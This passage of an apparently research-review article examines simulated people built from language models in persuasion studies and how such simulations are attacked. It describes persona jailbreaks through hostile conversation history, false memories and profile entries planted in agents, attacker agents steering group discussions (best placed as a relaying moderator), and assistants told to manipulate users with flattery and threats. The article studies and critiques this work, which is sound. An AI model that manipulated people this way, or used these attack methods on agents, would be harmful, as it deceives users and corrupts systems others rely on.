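When Pohl and colleagues removed demographics, personality scores or both from the personas for three of the models, the bias did not consistently rise or fall. Most of these traits did not predict which real people would change their minds, but some models responded to them anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, for example, changed opinions differently depending on how agreeable the persona was.

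The opening opinion mattered far more. When the models had to guess it from the rest of the persona, all six produced too few strong opinions. After they read the comments and updated these guesses, all six had a significant bias in their closing opinions. That bias may come from the wrong opening guesses rather than from worse updating. If a model guesses that a keen supporter of basic income is neutral, and then shifts her opinion by the right amount, her closing opinion will still be wrong.

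Researchers who study online debate often run simulations with many rounds, each starting from the opinions produced by the previous one. Even if the first round starts from real people's opinions, later rounds start from the model's. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting risk *simulation drift*. The simulated opinions can move away from any that real people would hold, and the model then updates from starting points where its answers are less reliable.

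Suppose 40% of a town holds strong views, and in each round the model wrongly moves a quarter of those people one step towards neutral. The share with strong views falls to 30% after one round, 23% after two and 17% after three. A researcher might report that discussion made the town more moderate, even though the model's error caused the entire change.

The experiment covered only one round, so it could not measure the predicted drift. The prediction is plausible because a model's preference for neutral answers would act again in every round. In a test of persuasion, if simulated people become more neutral during a long conversation, a persuader arguing with someone who holds a strong view will seem to have caused the change. A second conversation on an unrelated subject would show how much of the change happens without the persuader's arguments.

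### Replies that changed someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a much larger set of real arguments. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested the lookup table.) Their data come from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where Pohl and colleagues also got their comments. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

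The team took 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts, with one reply in each pair that had earned a delta and one that had not. Eight models played the posters. Each read the post as if it had written it, then read one reply and answered whether that reply had changed its view.

The team scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

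Here $p_o$ is the share of judgements on which the model and the poster agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than guessing. Half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that paid no attention to them would agree with the posters half of the time, however often it answered yes. With $p_e=0.5$, the formula becomes

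$$\kappa=1-2\,(\text{misses}+\text{false acceptances})$$

A miss is a reply that changed the poster's view but not the model's, and a false acceptance is the opposite. Both rates are shares of all judgements.

The eight models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. Even the best of them, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters only 59% of the time. Two models with similar scores behaved very differently:

| Share of all judgements | GLM-4.7 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
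|---|---|---|
| Reply changed both the poster's mind and the model's | 19.1% | 42.0% |
| Miss | 30.9% | 8.0% |
| Reply changed neither | 36.6% | 12.4% |
| False acceptance | 13.4% | 37.6% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Replies the model accepted, in total | 32.5% | 79.6% |

The posters had accepted half of these replies. GLM-4.7 accepted about a third, an excess response of −17.5 percentage points, and Gemini accepted four fifths, an excess response of +29.6 points. The two models have similar kappas even though GLM-4.7 is much too hard to persuade and Gemini is much too easy to persuade.

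Neither model was good at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones. Gemini accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM accepted 38% and 27%.

The models agreed with one another more than with people, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55. An argument chosen because it persuades one model may therefore be more likely to persuade another model than a person.

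The low scores are partly due to the task. A poster may have been persuaded later in the same discussion, or may have seen no reason to reward a reply that repeated another's point. The models also had no information about the posters beyond what was in the post. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to make the same judgements, so we don't know what score a good human guesser would get.

The posters are also an unusual group because they had asked strangers to persuade them, which people who see a campaign advert haven't done. A model that matched the posters perfectly might still be too easy to persuade as a stand-in for an ordinary voter. The 50% success rate doesn't show how persuadable even these posters were, because it comes from the way the team paired the replies.

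### What models find persuasive

Chen and colleagues measured how features of the posts and replies related to success, to find out what the posters and the models were responding to. The table shows odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that replies succeeded more often when the feature was stronger, and a value below 1 means that they succeeded less often.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
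| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

People and models differed most clearly in how they responded to new material. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply raised something their post had not mentioned, while replies that stayed close to the post did better with the models. An attacker who tuned a message on these models might end up repeating the reader's own vocabulary, which would make the message less persuasive to people.

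Chen and colleagues also say the models favour formatting such as bullet points. The evidence for this is thin, because the odds ratios were nearly the same, at 1.06 for people and 1.05 for models. The result was statistically significant for models and just missed significance for people, probably because the analysis of the models pooled eight sets of judgements.

Another language model labelled each reply as appealing to reason, emotion, credibility or a combination of these. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time, but there were only about 60 of them, or 1% of all replies. The finding that models overrate credibility is based on more data. Replies that combined all three appeals, which made up 15% of the total, persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66% of the time.

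### Playing the poster or watching from outside

The team then asked the model to predict, as an observer, whether the reply would change the poster's mind, rather than to play the poster. The two prompts were otherwise almost the same.

All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers than as the poster. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies as the poster and about 20% as an observer. Its misses rose from 8.0% to 38.2%, and its false acceptances fell from 37.6% to 8.6%. Its kappa was still very low, at about 0.06.

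Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is sycophancy, a tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. A model playing the poster talks directly to the challenger, while a model playing an observer does not. People usually show the opposite pattern, expecting persuasive messages to affect others more than themselves.

The model's role is therefore another setting, like those Cummins varied, that can determine a result even when the choice looks reasonable. Changing the role brought the models closer to people in how they weighted most features of the text, but none of the models became reliable.

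### Belief during a conversation

The Reddit studies measured the effect of one batch of comments or a single reply. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* follows people through whole conversations on a platform called PersuasionTrace. The persuader, GPT-5, argues against each person's opening view, and its instructions allow it to lie. The person rates the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. The researchers analysed 255 rounds, some in speech and some about a decision in the participant's own life.

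GPT-5 moved people significantly more than control conversations on unrelated topics did, although there were only nine control conversations. The most detailed results come from 84 rounds about the claim that social media are making people stupid. The team sorted people into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. The 44 people in the first group barely moved, ending 0.04 closer to GPT-5's position on a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 in the second group moved a lot early on, then drifted partway back and ended 0.44 closer.

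The overall average, about 0.23, isn't typical of either group. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, so finding two groups doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. The split does fit Pohl and colleagues' finding that many people don't change their views at all while others change them a lot.

The researchers then replaced the participant with three kinds of simulated person. The first was an ordinary language model given a prompt and an opening belief. The second was also given a description of how the person's beliefs fit together. The third kept track of those beliefs in a separate program.

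To test whether the simulated people were too easy to persuade, the team wrote a naive persuader that only repeats itself. Every message reads "This proposition is true", or "false", followed by the claim. The score is

$$\text{naive excess}=\text{average movement with the naive persuader}-\text{average movement with GPT-5}$$

The ordinary simulated person scored +0.076, so bare repetition moved it more than GPT-5's arguments did. The one with the description scored +0.098, and the one with the separate program scored −0.069. In one case about internet censorship, the naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated person's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 left it at 0.03.

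The side the persuader took also mattered too much. One simulated person who strongly opposed restoring felons' right to vote moved by 0.92 when the persuader argued in favour. When the same model started strongly in favour and the persuader argued against, it did not move at all.

### How the belief network updates

The separate program is a Bayesian network, which is a set of beliefs whose probabilities depend on one another. The claim about social media might depend on the belief that short videos shorten people's attention spans. A language model proposes the related beliefs for each claim, and a second model supplies the probabilities.

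After each message, a language model splits the text into individual arguments. It judges how strongly each argument supports the persuader's goal ($p$, from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to each belief ($r$, from 0 to 1), and how much it appeals to reason, emotion or credibility. Each simulated person responds to only one of these appeals, and this determines the argument's force $\phi$. The program then calculates

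$$f=\frac{\phi}{3}\,r,\qquad u=2(p-0.5),\qquad \text{multiplier}=\begin{cases}1+f\,u & \text{if } u>0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1+f\,|u|} & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

and multiplies the odds of the belief by the result.

Suppose a simulated person gives the belief about attention spans a probability of 40%. She would give the claim about social media a probability of 80% if that belief were true and 30% if it were false, so she currently gives it 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. GPT-5 then makes an argument about attention spans with $f=0.5$ and $p=0.9$. The argument multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, which raises its probability from 40% to about 48% and the probability of the claim from 50% to about 54%. A language model then writes her reply to match.

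As long as $f$ is no greater than 1, a single argument can at most double the odds of a belief, so the simulated person can't jump from 0.03 to 0.92 after one sentence. A message that only repeats the claim also contains little reason, emotion or credibility, so its force is close to zero. The network's resistance to the naive persuader therefore comes largely from its rules rather than from what it learned from people. The team assumed that repetition wouldn't persuade real people, but did not try the naive persuader on them. The ordinary simulated person very probably overreacts, but we can't calculate by how much without a human baseline.

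The network scored about as high as real people for human-likeness, but the judge was a language model that read 50 conversations of each kind. A more direct test compared the simulated people's final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar ones. The error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for each of the other two simulated people, and 0.151 when another real person was used for the comparison. PersuasionTrace presents these small differences, which come from a single claim, as a pilot result.

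Three simulated people were about equally accurate with GPT-5's ordinary arguments but reacted completely differently to mindless repetition. Checking a simulated person against human data on ordinary messages would not have revealed the weakness.

### Manipulation tests without people

Testing whether an AI system can manipulate people raises ethical problems, which simulated people seem to offer a way to avoid. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, a hackathon project, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told AI assistants to steer simulated users towards bad decisions in eight kinds of situation. In one, a user was deciding whether to report misconduct at work. The assistant praised his father's integrity, warned him that he might lose his job, and reassured him that a softer approach would protect his career and his dog's food supply.

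When the assistants could plan ahead, the simulated users accepted their recommendation in 36% of scenarios with an extra conversational turn and 15% without one. Pi and colleagues conclude that people are at greater risk in longer conversations. That may be true, but the figures don't establish it, because a language model inclined to agree with whoever is talking to it might well give way more often in a longer conversation even if a person would not.

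The study's other findings depend much less on whether the simulated users are realistic, because they describe how the assistants and the detection method behaved. The assistants produced flattery and threats when told to manipulate. The detection method missed 73% of the malicious assistants when it gave a yes or no, and 20% when it gave a score. These results might change with real users, who would say different things.

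*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from researchers at Google DeepMind, also separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether those tactics change what people believe or do. The researchers measured these changes in nine studies with 10,101 human participants across the UK, the US and India, including a control group that read information cards instead of talking to the model. Simulated users can help measure how often a model uses the tactics, but they provide at best a guess about how real participants would respond.

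In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had language models with personas try to persuade other models that played skeptics. Roy writes that human skeptics would have been ideal but weren't practical, and assumes that models can take their place because they learned from human writing. The thesis ranks models as persuaders by how much they changed the distribution of the skeptics' answers, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ in any direction, so a skeptic who reacted against an argument would also raise the persuader's score.

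Such rankings may change when a different simulated person is used. PersuasionTrace compared the naive persuader, which repeats one sentence, with five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The naive persuader was the second most persuasive of the six against the ordinary simulated person, the most persuasive against the one with the description, and the least persuasive against the network. A safety test using either of the first two would have made the naive persuader look more dangerous than most of the language models.

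Even a simulated user's politeness can affect test results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes an experiment on customer-service-style tasks in which researchers told a simulated user to say "please", "thank you" and "sorry" less often. The assistant's overall success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%, but 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty.

### Choosing messages on a simulated audience

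Advertisers and campaigns have a different use for simulated people. They can write many messages, try them all on a simulated audience and send the winner to real people. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated effects track the real ones. If both are roughly bell-shaped, the expected real effect of the winner is

$$\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,m$$

where $\mu$ is the average real effect of all the messages, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real effects, and $m$ depends on the number of messages (about 2.5 for a hundred).

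If a pharmacy wrote a hundred leaflets that would raise willingness to take a tablet by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the best leaflet would raise it by about 9 points. The pharmacy could test the leaflets on simulated people and choose the one with the largest effect. If simulated effects correlate with real ones at 0.85, as in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, that leaflet should raise real willingness by about 8 points. The expected rise would be about 5 points with a correlation of 0.2, and 4 points with a correlation of zero, as in Pohl and colleagues' rankings, which is the same as for a leaflet chosen at random.

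So the correlation can be imperfect, but it must hold for the highest-scoring messages as well as the typical ones. As in the choice games, a thorough search may find cases where the model's predictions about people are wrong. If we added the naive persuader's sentence to the hundred leaflets, an ordinary simulated audience might well choose it.

This is an even greater concern when a program learns to persuade by practising on simulated people, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) used a simulated user to train a model for conversations such as asking for a charity donation. To check the simulated user, the researchers showed three annotators 50 pairs of conversations, one with a person and one with the simulation. The annotators labelled 48% as human and 32% as simulated, and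 couldn't tell for the other 20%. This shows that the simulated user writes much as a person does, but it could still donate far more readily than a person would.

Training on a more varied audience may help. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models that practised on simulated people with several ways of weighing evidence changed beliefs more on new cases than models that practised only on ideal reasoners. The models trained on the varied audience learned to anticipate objections and to handle weak evidence more carefully. These skills seem likely to work on people too, but the reported gains are in simulated beliefs.

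The experiments on choice games did include a test on real people, and most of the steering carried over. A short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that developed persuasive messages on simulated people and then tested them on real ones. Such studies may exist, but PersuasionTrace also lists this test as future work.

A good test would need three groups of real people. One would get the message that did best on the simulated audience, another would get a message picked at random from the same set, and the third would get no message. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether the message works. Only comparing the first two would show whether testing on the simulated audience had helped in choosing it, since a competent writer's message might have moved people just as far without any simulation.

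## Attacks through memory, profile and companions

An attacker who can edit a simulated person's profile or memories can change her stated beliefs more easily than one who has to persuade her with arguments, because the model will treat the false text as part of her own life. If she belongs to a simulated group, the attacker can also plant a companion who repeats the same claim in every round.

### Where a simulated person's identity is kept

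A language model carries nothing over from one answer to the next, so before each answer the software running it assembles a text describing whom the model is playing and what has happened so far. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for agents, which are language models that software runs repeatedly so that they can act over time. A profile sets the agent's identity and role, a memory collects what happens to it, and a reflection step writes the agent's own conclusions back into memory. The text normally also includes the current conversation.

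| Where the text is | When the model reads it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Before every answer | Until someone corrects the profile |
| Stored memories | When the software picks them as relevant | As long as they stay in the store, or longer if a reflection repeats them |
| Conversation so far | Before every answer in that conversation | Until the conversation ends or the software drops its oldest part |

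Suppose a pharmacy simulates a patient called Ruth, who has 500 stored memories, and the software adds the ten most relevant to the prompt for each question. Someone adds a false memory that blood-pressure tablets once made her faint. The software will almost certainly retrieve that memory when the pharmacy asks about the tablets, but not when it asks about bus routes, so Ruth will answer questions about buses as before. A spot check with general questions would therefore miss the false memory.

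Reflection can make the damage harder to undo. If the software asks the model to sum up what Ruth has learned about herself, the model may write "I don't tolerate medicines well", and this may be stored too. Deleting the false memory then leaves the conclusion in place, and it can still affect her answers about vaccines as well as tablets.

The conversation is the easiest part to reach, since anyone who talks to Ruth adds to it. It also contains her own replies, so once a persuader gets her to say that she distrusts her doctor, that statement is part of the model's input for each later answer, and those answers may well stay consistent with it.

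Stated beliefs can also change without an attacker, as text builds up in a model's context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng et al., 2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. Such changes could add to the simulation drift that Pohl and colleagues predicted. A test of an attack therefore needs a comparison conversation of the same length, ideally on the same subject, without an attacker.

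### Hostile conversation history

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, tested whether hostile conversation history could reverse a personality that a developer had assigned to a model. The attacker could send messages as a user but could not touch the developer's instructions, the model's parameters or its replies. Before and after the attack, the model filled in questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which give each trait a score from 1 to 5. The measure of success is

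$$\text{success}=\frac{100}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;d_i\,(\text{after}_i-\text{before}_i)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of traits under attack and $d_i$ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the attacker wants trait $i$ to rise or fall. The largest possible change is 4 points. If an outgoing persona starts at 4.6 for extraversion and ends at 1.4, it has moved 3.2 points in the attacker's direction, a success of 80%.

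The table shows the results on one of the three questionnaires and what happened when the researchers filled the conversation with unrelated material such as code and legal text.

| Model | Hostile history | Unrelated filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 77% | 2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 2% |
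| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 2% |
| ChatHaruhi | 45% | 7% |

The filler column rules out length alone as the cause. It doesn't show how much an ordinary, friendly conversation about personality would have moved the scores, and Geng and colleagues' results suggest that it may have had some effect.

Sandhan and colleagues did not run the attack on people, but a sociable woman is very unlikely to start describing herself as a recluse because of what someone typed to her a few minutes earlier. Nearly all of the shift is therefore probably excess response.

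Attacking one trait also changed others. Openness and extraversion correlated at 0.94 in the models, compared with about 0.43 in studies of people. Openness and neuroticism correlated at −0.96, compared with a weak −0.17 in people. An attack that made a simulated customer less outgoing would probably also make the customer more anxious and less curious, so a study of any of these traits would give the wrong result.

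ChatHaruhi, the model that moved least, is built for role-playing. Sandhan and colleagues think it resisted because its developers fine-tuned it on fixed characters and because it looks up stored material about a character before it answers. Long interview transcripts might protect digital twins in a similar way, but the protection is limited, since a different attack moved ChatHaruhi by 54%. The hostile history only slightly reduced the models' scores on reasoning tests, so a developer who monitors only ability could easily miss the change. Existing safeguards helped in part but weakened when the attack continued.

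### False beliefs in a profile or memory

A planted belief can change how an agent treats others even if it contains no instruction to do so. Wang and colleagues showed this with a classic social psychology task in which people in arbitrary groups divide points between members of their own group and the other group, and tend to favour their own.

The researchers put 64 agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to split points between two recipients, where more for one always meant less for the other. When both groups were AI agents, the agents favoured their own group. When the researchers described the other group as human, the favouritism disappeared, and the agents divided the points about as evenly between groups as within them.

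Wang and colleagues then planted a false belief that the other side was not human, either in the agents' profiles or in their memories. Both versions consistently brought back the bias against humans. The profile version needed only one change, made before the agent started, and its effect lasted even when later prompts mentioned real people. The memory version worked gradually, as false entries accumulated. They also report that defences can reduce the risk.

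A real person might well become less generous too if someone convinced her that her partner in a game was a computer program. But convincing her would take some work, because she could ask the person telling her how they knew, or notice that her partner made jokes. A false entry in a simulated person's profile skips this stage, because the agent starts with the belief and has no record of where it came from. The relevant human baseline therefore includes both how many people would accept the false claim and what they would do after accepting it.

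### One stubborn member in a group

In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen published a rule for how people in a group revise their opinions. It also helps to explain how one planted member can sway a simulated group. If $x_i(t)$ is member $i$'s opinion after round $t$, then

$$x_i(t+1)=s\,x_i(0)+(1-s)\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

where $s$ is the member's stubbornness, from 0 to 1, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that member $i$ gives to member $j$. The weights add up to 1. In words, each new opinion is a compromise between what the member thought at the start and the weighted average of what the others think now.

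Suppose four simulated patients start at 0, meaning that they consider a tablet safe, and an attacker stays fixed at 1, meaning that it is dangerous. Each patient weights the other four members equally. By symmetry, the patients always share the same opinion $x$, and once they settle,

$$x=(1-s)\left(\tfrac{3}{4}x+\tfrac{1}{4}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1-s}{1+3s}$$

| | $s=0$ | $s=0.2$ | $s=0.5$ |
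|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Where they settle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With no stubbornness ($s = 0$), the patients end up at the attacker's opinion of 1, even though they outnumber the attacker four to one. A stubbornness of 0.2 halves that to 0.5. Adding patients weakens the attack further, but only if they are stubborn. With $m$ patients, the opinion settles at $(1-s)/(1+s(m-1))$, so twenty patients with a stubbornness of 0.2 would end up at 0.17. A thousand patients with no stubbornness would still end up at 1, only more slowly.

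*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the rule describes groups of language models. Its version of the rule adds a term for the weight each member gives its own latest opinion. Groups of four, six or eight agents, including one attacker, discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. In each round, every agent reported how likely it thought each answer was. The attacker had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer.

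The researchers fitted the rule's parameters to these reports. Across six models and two sets of questions, it explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in them. When they fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh, it still predicted 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. This is a good result for such a simple rule, but the test was not very demanding, because groups usually settle within ten rounds and opinions that have nearly stopped moving are easy to predict.

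The attacker's position in the group also matters. Abedini and colleagues measured how often agents that began with the right answer finished with a wrong one, on questions that the group got right without an attacker. In groups of six, the rate was 33% when every agent could read every other agent's messages. When all messages passed through one central agent, the rate was 65% if that agent was the attacker and 24% if the attacker was one of the others. In a simulated focus group where a moderator relays or summarizes what the members say, the moderator would therefore be the best target.

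Stubborn agents resist attacks better but have more trouble reaching agreement. Designers of a problem-solving team can choose the compromise that suits them, but a simulated focus group should be as stubborn as a real one. A useful experiment would fit the rule to a human group and a simulated one in the same discussion and compare the values of $s$. Abedini and colleagues had no reason to do this, since their agents were solving tasks.

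### What agents say and what they answer in private

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that most of a hostile agent's influence on a group discussion doesn't show up in the transcript, which is the obvious place to look for it in a simulated focus group. They had ten agents discuss a factual question, such as who wrote a particular novel, for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of the agents were attackers that kept arguing for the same plausible false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question separately and hid the reply from the group. They used six models and 143 questions.

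Without an attacker, 0.6% of the agents finished with the false answer in private. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

With three attackers, agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, it ignored the claim in its public message 37% of the time, endorsed it 34%, hedged 21% and rejected it 7%. Agents whose private answer was true publicly rejected the false claim in 62% of their turns and otherwise mostly stayed silent or hedged.

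Both answers are stated beliefs, one given to the group and the other to a researcher. There is no special reason to treat the private one as what the agent "really" thinks, because the model produces it from its persona and the last five rounds of the discussion, which the attackers helped to write. An agent might also have been reporting what the group had said, so Huang and colleagues went back to the saved discussions and asked the agents for their own view. The agents kept 86% of their false answers, and the share who finished with a false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. A language model judged all the answers and may have missed some subtle public endorsements, so the gap between public and private answers could be somewhat smaller than it looks.

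The best-known human experiments on conformity found the opposite pattern, in which people went along with a wrong majority in public but kept their own answer in private. But three attackers out of ten are a minority, and Huang and colleagues cite research in which minorities changed people's private judgements more than their public behaviour. The direction of the effect may therefore match how people behave. Its size is harder to compare, because most people do not know who wrote an obscure novel and might reasonably believe a confident companion. A fair comparison would use people who knew the answer beforehand.

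Models that gave the right answer before the discussion didn't reliably keep it. Two of them correctly answered the same 85% of one set of factual questions beforehand. With three attackers present, one finished with the false answer on 25% of the questions it had got right, and the other on 80%.

The false answer also spread through agents that were not attackers. An agent that didn't hold it had a 9% chance of switching to it in the next round if no non-attacker had adopted it yet, and a 66% chance if five or more had. About 80% of the eventual false answers were in place by the fourth round, so a researcher would need to check for them during the run to intervene in time.

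Huang and colleagues also tested whether a larger group offers protection. A single agent facing one attacker finished with the false answer 45.6% of the time. On the same questions, agents in a group of nine facing one attacker did so 39.3% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule with equal weights predicts a much bigger benefit. If a lone agent ends up 45.6% of the way to the attacker's position, its stubbornness is 0.544, and nine such agents should end up only about 9% of the way. This comparison is rough because it treats the share of false answers as an average opinion. The agents probably gave the attacker much more than the one-ninth weight the rule assumes, perhaps because it argued for a definite answer every time while the others hedged.

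### Persuasion across a network

On a social network, people see only some of what others post, and a message may reach them through a friend who repeats it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of this, using the structures of five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 members. In each, one or two agents spent ten rounds trying to persuade the rest about one of 55 policy statements. The others could post, comment, repost or do nothing.

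After each round, the researchers asked every other agent how far it agreed with the statement, on a scale with seven options. Instead of taking the chosen option, they read the model's probability $p_k$ for each option $k$ and calculated

$$b=\sum_{k=1}^{7}p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. This detects movement that a written answer can hide. If an agent's probability for option 5 rises from 55% to 90% and the rest is on option 4, it will usually write down option 5 both times, but $b$ rises from 0.59 to 0.65.

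With a single persuader, between 69% and 83% of agents in the four sparser networks, depending on the model, moved at least 0.10 towards its position. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. Agents who spread the persuader's message had typically moved a good deal by this measure beforehand, but they rarely said so in their posts, as in Huang and colleagues' discussions. Messages that other agents passed on also had some influence, though less than the persuader's own.

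With two persuaders on opposite sides, the agents' average opinion ended up close to the one the model gave with no persona, network or messages. If two campaigns in a simulated public debate post equally persuasive messages, the simulated public may therefore drift back to the base model's default opinion, and the researcher may report this as the side that would win. An attacker would then gain more from choosing the base model than from writing better posts.

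The starting opinions also came from the network. Agents closer to a persuader started out more favourable to it, so the effects of position and prior opinion are hard to separate. The simulations have no human counterpart, so we don't know whether real users of those networks would have changed their opinions more or less than the agents did.

### Agents that refuse at first

An agent that turns down a bad suggestion may still accept it later. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 agents trying to reach destinations in a simplified New York, while 100 others tried to talk them into routes past billboards. None of the agents could tell who was on which side. The researchers repeatedly retrained the travellers to resist, and they rejected more than 90% of the bad suggestions, but even in the best round of training, 70.7% of them visited a billboard location at some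 point.

In a later analysis of 1,500 journeys, Sinha and colleagues found that 84.6% of the agents that first refused a bad suggestion were eventually manipulated. This is partly because an agent that independently rejects each suggestion with 90% probability still has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of the next ten. An agent that refuses in a single-attempt safety test will therefore look much safer than it is.

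Sinha and colleagues found that 94.8% of agents approached more than once visited a billboard, compared with 56.6% of those approached once. They sorted existing records by rules of thumb to get these figures, and they describe the analysis as diagnostic, not as proof of cause. An agent that is already lost stays on the streets longer, so it meets more persuaders and passes more billboards. Repeated approaches probably do work, but these numbers likely exaggerate their effect.

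### Which agents stood in for people

None of these agents was a digital twin, and most weren't meant to represent people. Sinha and colleagues' travellers and Abedini and colleagues' problem-solvers were AI systems with a task. Wang and colleagues' agents acted as AI agents facing humans. Sandhan and colleagues gave models personalities mainly for use as tutors and other assistants, although they also mention survey research. Huang and colleagues gave their agents ordinary personas for a discussion, but no particular person or population to match. The network simulations come closest, because their agents behaved like users of a social network and held opinions on policy. But each persona described the agent's current opinion and wasn't based on any real user's views.

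The attacks could still work on simulated people, which use the same kinds of model, profile and memory. The percentages are a poor guide to how well they would work, since a detailed persona may make a twin's answers harder to change than a one-line personality does.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, argue that many simulated societies reveal what the researchers hope to find. PIMMUR stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, keep a memory, and be unaware of the hypothesis. The researcher's instructions should control them as little as possible, and the results should be realistic, meaning checked against data on people. Of 34 published simulations that the team could assess, only three met all six requirements. Five language models that read the instructions from these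 studies correctly guessed what each study was about 47.6% of the time.

A model may reproduce a famous result because it has read about it, as Peng and colleagues suspected their twins did with the default effect. Zhou and colleagues reran five simulations to see how far the designs had shaped the results. One, about fake news, included a one-sentence instruction to favour information that fitted the agents' existing beliefs. That instruction produced much of the effect the simulation was meant to discover, since 56% of the agents believed the news with it and 33% without it.

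Another simulation tested a theory that people sort themselves into stable patterns of friends and enemies, for example by befriending an enemy's enemy. When the instructions stated who was friends with whom, 60.7% of the groups of three formed such a pattern. When the agents had to work out the friendships from conversation, only 34.4% did. Some of the drop could come from agents misjudging who their friends were. But when the instructions made the purpose clear, agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning, which strongly suggests they had recognised it.

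The corrected versions don't necessarily behave more like people. In most of the five cases, Zhou and colleagues showed only that an effect shrank or changed. The clearest exception was a simulation of how friendship networks grow, where hiding each agent's number of friends brought the result closer to the pattern in Twitter data.

Zhou and colleagues apply their principles strictly only when researchers claim that a simulation reproduces or predicts how people behave. By that standard, the objection does not affect the main results of Sandhan and colleagues or of Sinha and colleagues. They claim that certain attacks work on certain models, and that claim holds even if an attack works because the model has inferred what is going on.

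This objection has more force against Wang and colleagues' explanation of their results. They attribute the agents' favouritism to patterns of group behaviour absorbed from human data, and its disappearance to a norm about how to treat humans. But dividing points between arbitrary groups is one of the best-known tasks in social psychology, so the agents may have been reproducing a published result from their training data. They may also have become fair when humans appeared because the situation resembled a test of whether AI treats people well. A less recognisable task, such as dividing appointments between two clinics, would help distinguish these explanations.

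The possibility that models recognise a conformity experiment is a less convincing explanation for hidden belief collapse. A model that did so would most likely imitate the famous result, agreeing in public while keeping its own answer in private. Huang and colleagues' agents did the reverse. They also had no instructions about the question under discussion and no warning that some members might be hostile.

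Abedini and colleagues' study has a problem with control, because its prompts told agents how agreeable or persuasive to be. The fitted stubbornness therefore partly reflects the researchers' choices. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the rule describes the agents' opinions, but it makes the fitted values unsuitable for predicting a human group. The same applies to the network simulations, where the researchers chose both the starting opinions and the persuaders. These simulations can show how a message travels among the agents, but a campaign that used them to forecast voters' responses would be making the kind of claim that the PIMMUR principles were written to address.

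## Poisoned training data and automated survey respondents

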